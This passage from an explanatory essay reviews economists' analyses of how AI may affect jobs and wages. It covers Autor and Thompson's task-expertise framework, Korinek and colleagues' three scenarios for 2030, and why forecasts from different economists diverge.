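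Albrecht also points to an official projection that jobs for software developers will grow by 17.9 per cent between 2024 and 2034. The projection may be right, but it can't confirm the pattern.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Partial automation can raise or lower a worker's pay, depending on which tasks it removes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson studied how the tasks in 303 American occupations changed between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the words in its description were.

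Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Accounting software automated filing and basic arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people could do the job and their pay rose. Scanners and stock-control systems automated the inventory clerk's tracking and pricing, leaving counting and stocking shelves. Many more people could do that work, and the competition held down pay.

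| | Wage | Employment | Total pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Computers helped the accounting clerks and hurt the inventory clerks if we look at wages, but did the opposite if we look at jobs or total pay.

Whether a task counts as expert work depends on who does it. Senior programmers are glad to hand basic coding to AI, but it is most of what junior programmers can offer an employer. Autor and Thompson therefore expect AI to lower starting pay in programming, and think it might increase the number of junior jobs by opening them to people with weaker technical skills. The evidence on young workers so far points to fewer junior jobs. Autor and Thompson can explain this too, because they find that an occupation that loses tasks of any kind tends to need fewer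 people. But because their framework can explain either outcome, it is less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular job.

The framework also applies only if people keep doing some of the tasks. If machines took over both the arithmetic and the reconciliations, there would be no accounting clerks left to become more expert. Autor and Thompson take this possibility seriously and describe a future in which beachfront property is still scarce but labour isn't. But they also note that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. That is good evidence that new work keeps appearing, though until now employers have had to hire people to do it.

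### Three scenarios for 2030

Economists increasingly describe several scenarios instead of giving one forecast. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), for example, combines different amounts of productivity growth, inequality, job displacement and income from capital. The most detailed scenarios for jobs are in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September. That paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

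Their model has two groups of workers. Cognitive workers are managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff, and AI can do some of their tasks. Everyone else, such as electricians and builders, does work that AI can't touch. The share of all tasks that AI performs is

*m* × *d*,

where *m* is the share of tasks it can affect and *d* is the share of cases in which people actually use it for them. If *a* is the productivity gain on each of those tasks, on a logarithmic scale, AI raises the productivity of the whole economy by roughly

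0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*,

where 0.6 is labour's initial share of income. In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more than that, because firms also invest in more capital.

AI does some of its tasks alone and the rest alongside a worker. When it works alone, the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital. Some cognitive workers then have to look for jobs in the other group, which takes time and causes unemployment.

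| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP* | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income* | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income* | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
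| Cognitive workers' wage* | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage* | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

(Rows with an asterisk give the difference from an economy without AI.)

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter but labour income hardly changes. If output without AI is 100, workers receive 60 per cent of it, or 60. With AI, output is about 132 and workers receive 45 per cent, or about 60. All the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Among workers, the cognitive group's total pay falls by 31 per cent, and the other group's total pay rises by nearly the same sum.

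Labour income stays level only because of the numbers chosen for the scenario. Korinek and colleagues also vary how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. If capital is slow to expand, output reaches only 121 and labour's share falls to 41 per cent, which leaves workers with about 50. If firms can add as much capital as they like without driving up its cost, output reaches 143 and workers get 49 per cent of it, or about 70.

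The same technology can also destroy jobs or cut pay, depending on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages fall by 42 per cent if they adjust freely, and only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 3 per cent higher than without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

Electricians and builders do so well because cheap cognitive work makes their own work more valuable, much as planning machines raised deliverers' pay in the example used to illustrate Restrepo's model. They would lose this advantage if robots learned to do their jobs. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also leaves out the fall in spending that Imas worries would follow if workers lost their income.

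Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it in about 10 per cent of those cases, so it performed about 1.4 per cent of the economy's tasks. That equals the work of more than two million Americans. AI could therefore account for a good part of the missing white-collar jobs, but only if most of the work it did led employers to leave jobs unfilled.

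All three scenarios start from this estimate and stay close together until after 2027. AI's small effect on national employment and pay so far is therefore consistent with both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one. Much depends on adoption. Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI won't affect the economy, however capable it is, if "nobody uses it".

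### Why economists give different answers

The Wall Street Journal asked a panel of 16 economists about AI and jobs. Chandar, who was on the panel, reports that everyone expected AI to raise productivity. Five predicted a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two a net gain.

The five who predicted job losses were Chandar, Restrepo, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson and Justin Wolfers. Chandar had in mind a future about 50 years away in which many people are rich enough to stop working, which is closer to Musk's optional work than to Lin's unemployable humans. Chandar also suspects that some of the eight who answered "no change" meant a small change and others meant an uncertain one.

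Economists who seem to disagree may therefore be talking about different periods, different machines or different outcomes.

| | Period | What AI can do | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autor and Thompson | To 2030 | Somewhat more than now, with faster progress | Most adults still work, in familiar kinds of job |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | To 2030 | Half of all tasks, none of them physical | Labour income is flat and unemployment is 12% |
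| Chandar | About 50 years | Most physical tasks too | Fewer people choose to work |
| Economic Forces | No date | 85% of the economy | Labour share of at least 4.5% |
| Restrepo | No date | Every task | People earn wages, but the labour share approaches zero |

All five could be right. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" about 2030 but less certain about 2040 and 2050, so they needn't disagree with Chandar. Restrepo's prediction of job losses on the panel is compatible with his model, in which everybody has work, because the model takes the number of workers as given and so can't be used to answer the panel's question.

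Korinek, Autor and Martha Gimbel, whose research covers different periods, debated AI and jobs in the Wall Street Journal in June 2026. Gimbel led a 2025 Yale Budget Lab study, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, which found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Because that finding covers the recent past, it doesn't contradict Korinek's scenarios for 2030 or his work with Suh on an economy in which machines can do everything.

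Some of the disagreement is real, because Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios cover the same years and outcomes and can't both come true. Economists differ over which is more plausible because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, how quickly firms will adopt it and whether automation will keep creating new tasks for people.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes its opening, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The statement says this could bring large-scale job displacement, but also major gains in living standards. It uses only "may" and "could", so someone who thought mass displacement quite unlikely could still have signed it. The signatures are good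 evidence that prominent economists take the possibility seriously, but they don't show how many expect it.

### Learning about full automation from a partly automated economy

The number of horses in the United States grew more than sixfold between 1840 and 1920, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted further growth.

The same thing could happen to wages. In the invented economy with planning and delivery, machines do the planning and 100 people do all the delivering, until the machines can deliver too.

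| Units of compute | What machines can do | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | Planning | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1,600 | Planning | 4.0 | 50% |
| 4,000 | Planning | 6.3 | 50% |
| 4,000 | Planning and delivery | 2.0 | 9% |

An economist with data from only the first three rows would see wages triple while the labour share stayed constant. The data would be accurate, but the economist could not predict the last row from it. It would be more useful to know the cost of delivering a parcel by machine and how fast that cost was falling.

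Employment data are more useful for studying the transition, including how quickly firms adopt AI, how long displaced workers take to find new jobs, and whether new human tasks are keeping pace with automation. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks appeared in the United States about as fast as old ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast over the next thirty years. If the rate of new tasks fell towards zero, that would be an early sign of the extreme scenario. A high rate would be less reassuring than it used to be, because machines might soon learn the new tasks too.

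How much extra buyers would pay for a person could still matter when machines can do everything, but payroll statistics don't measure that premium.
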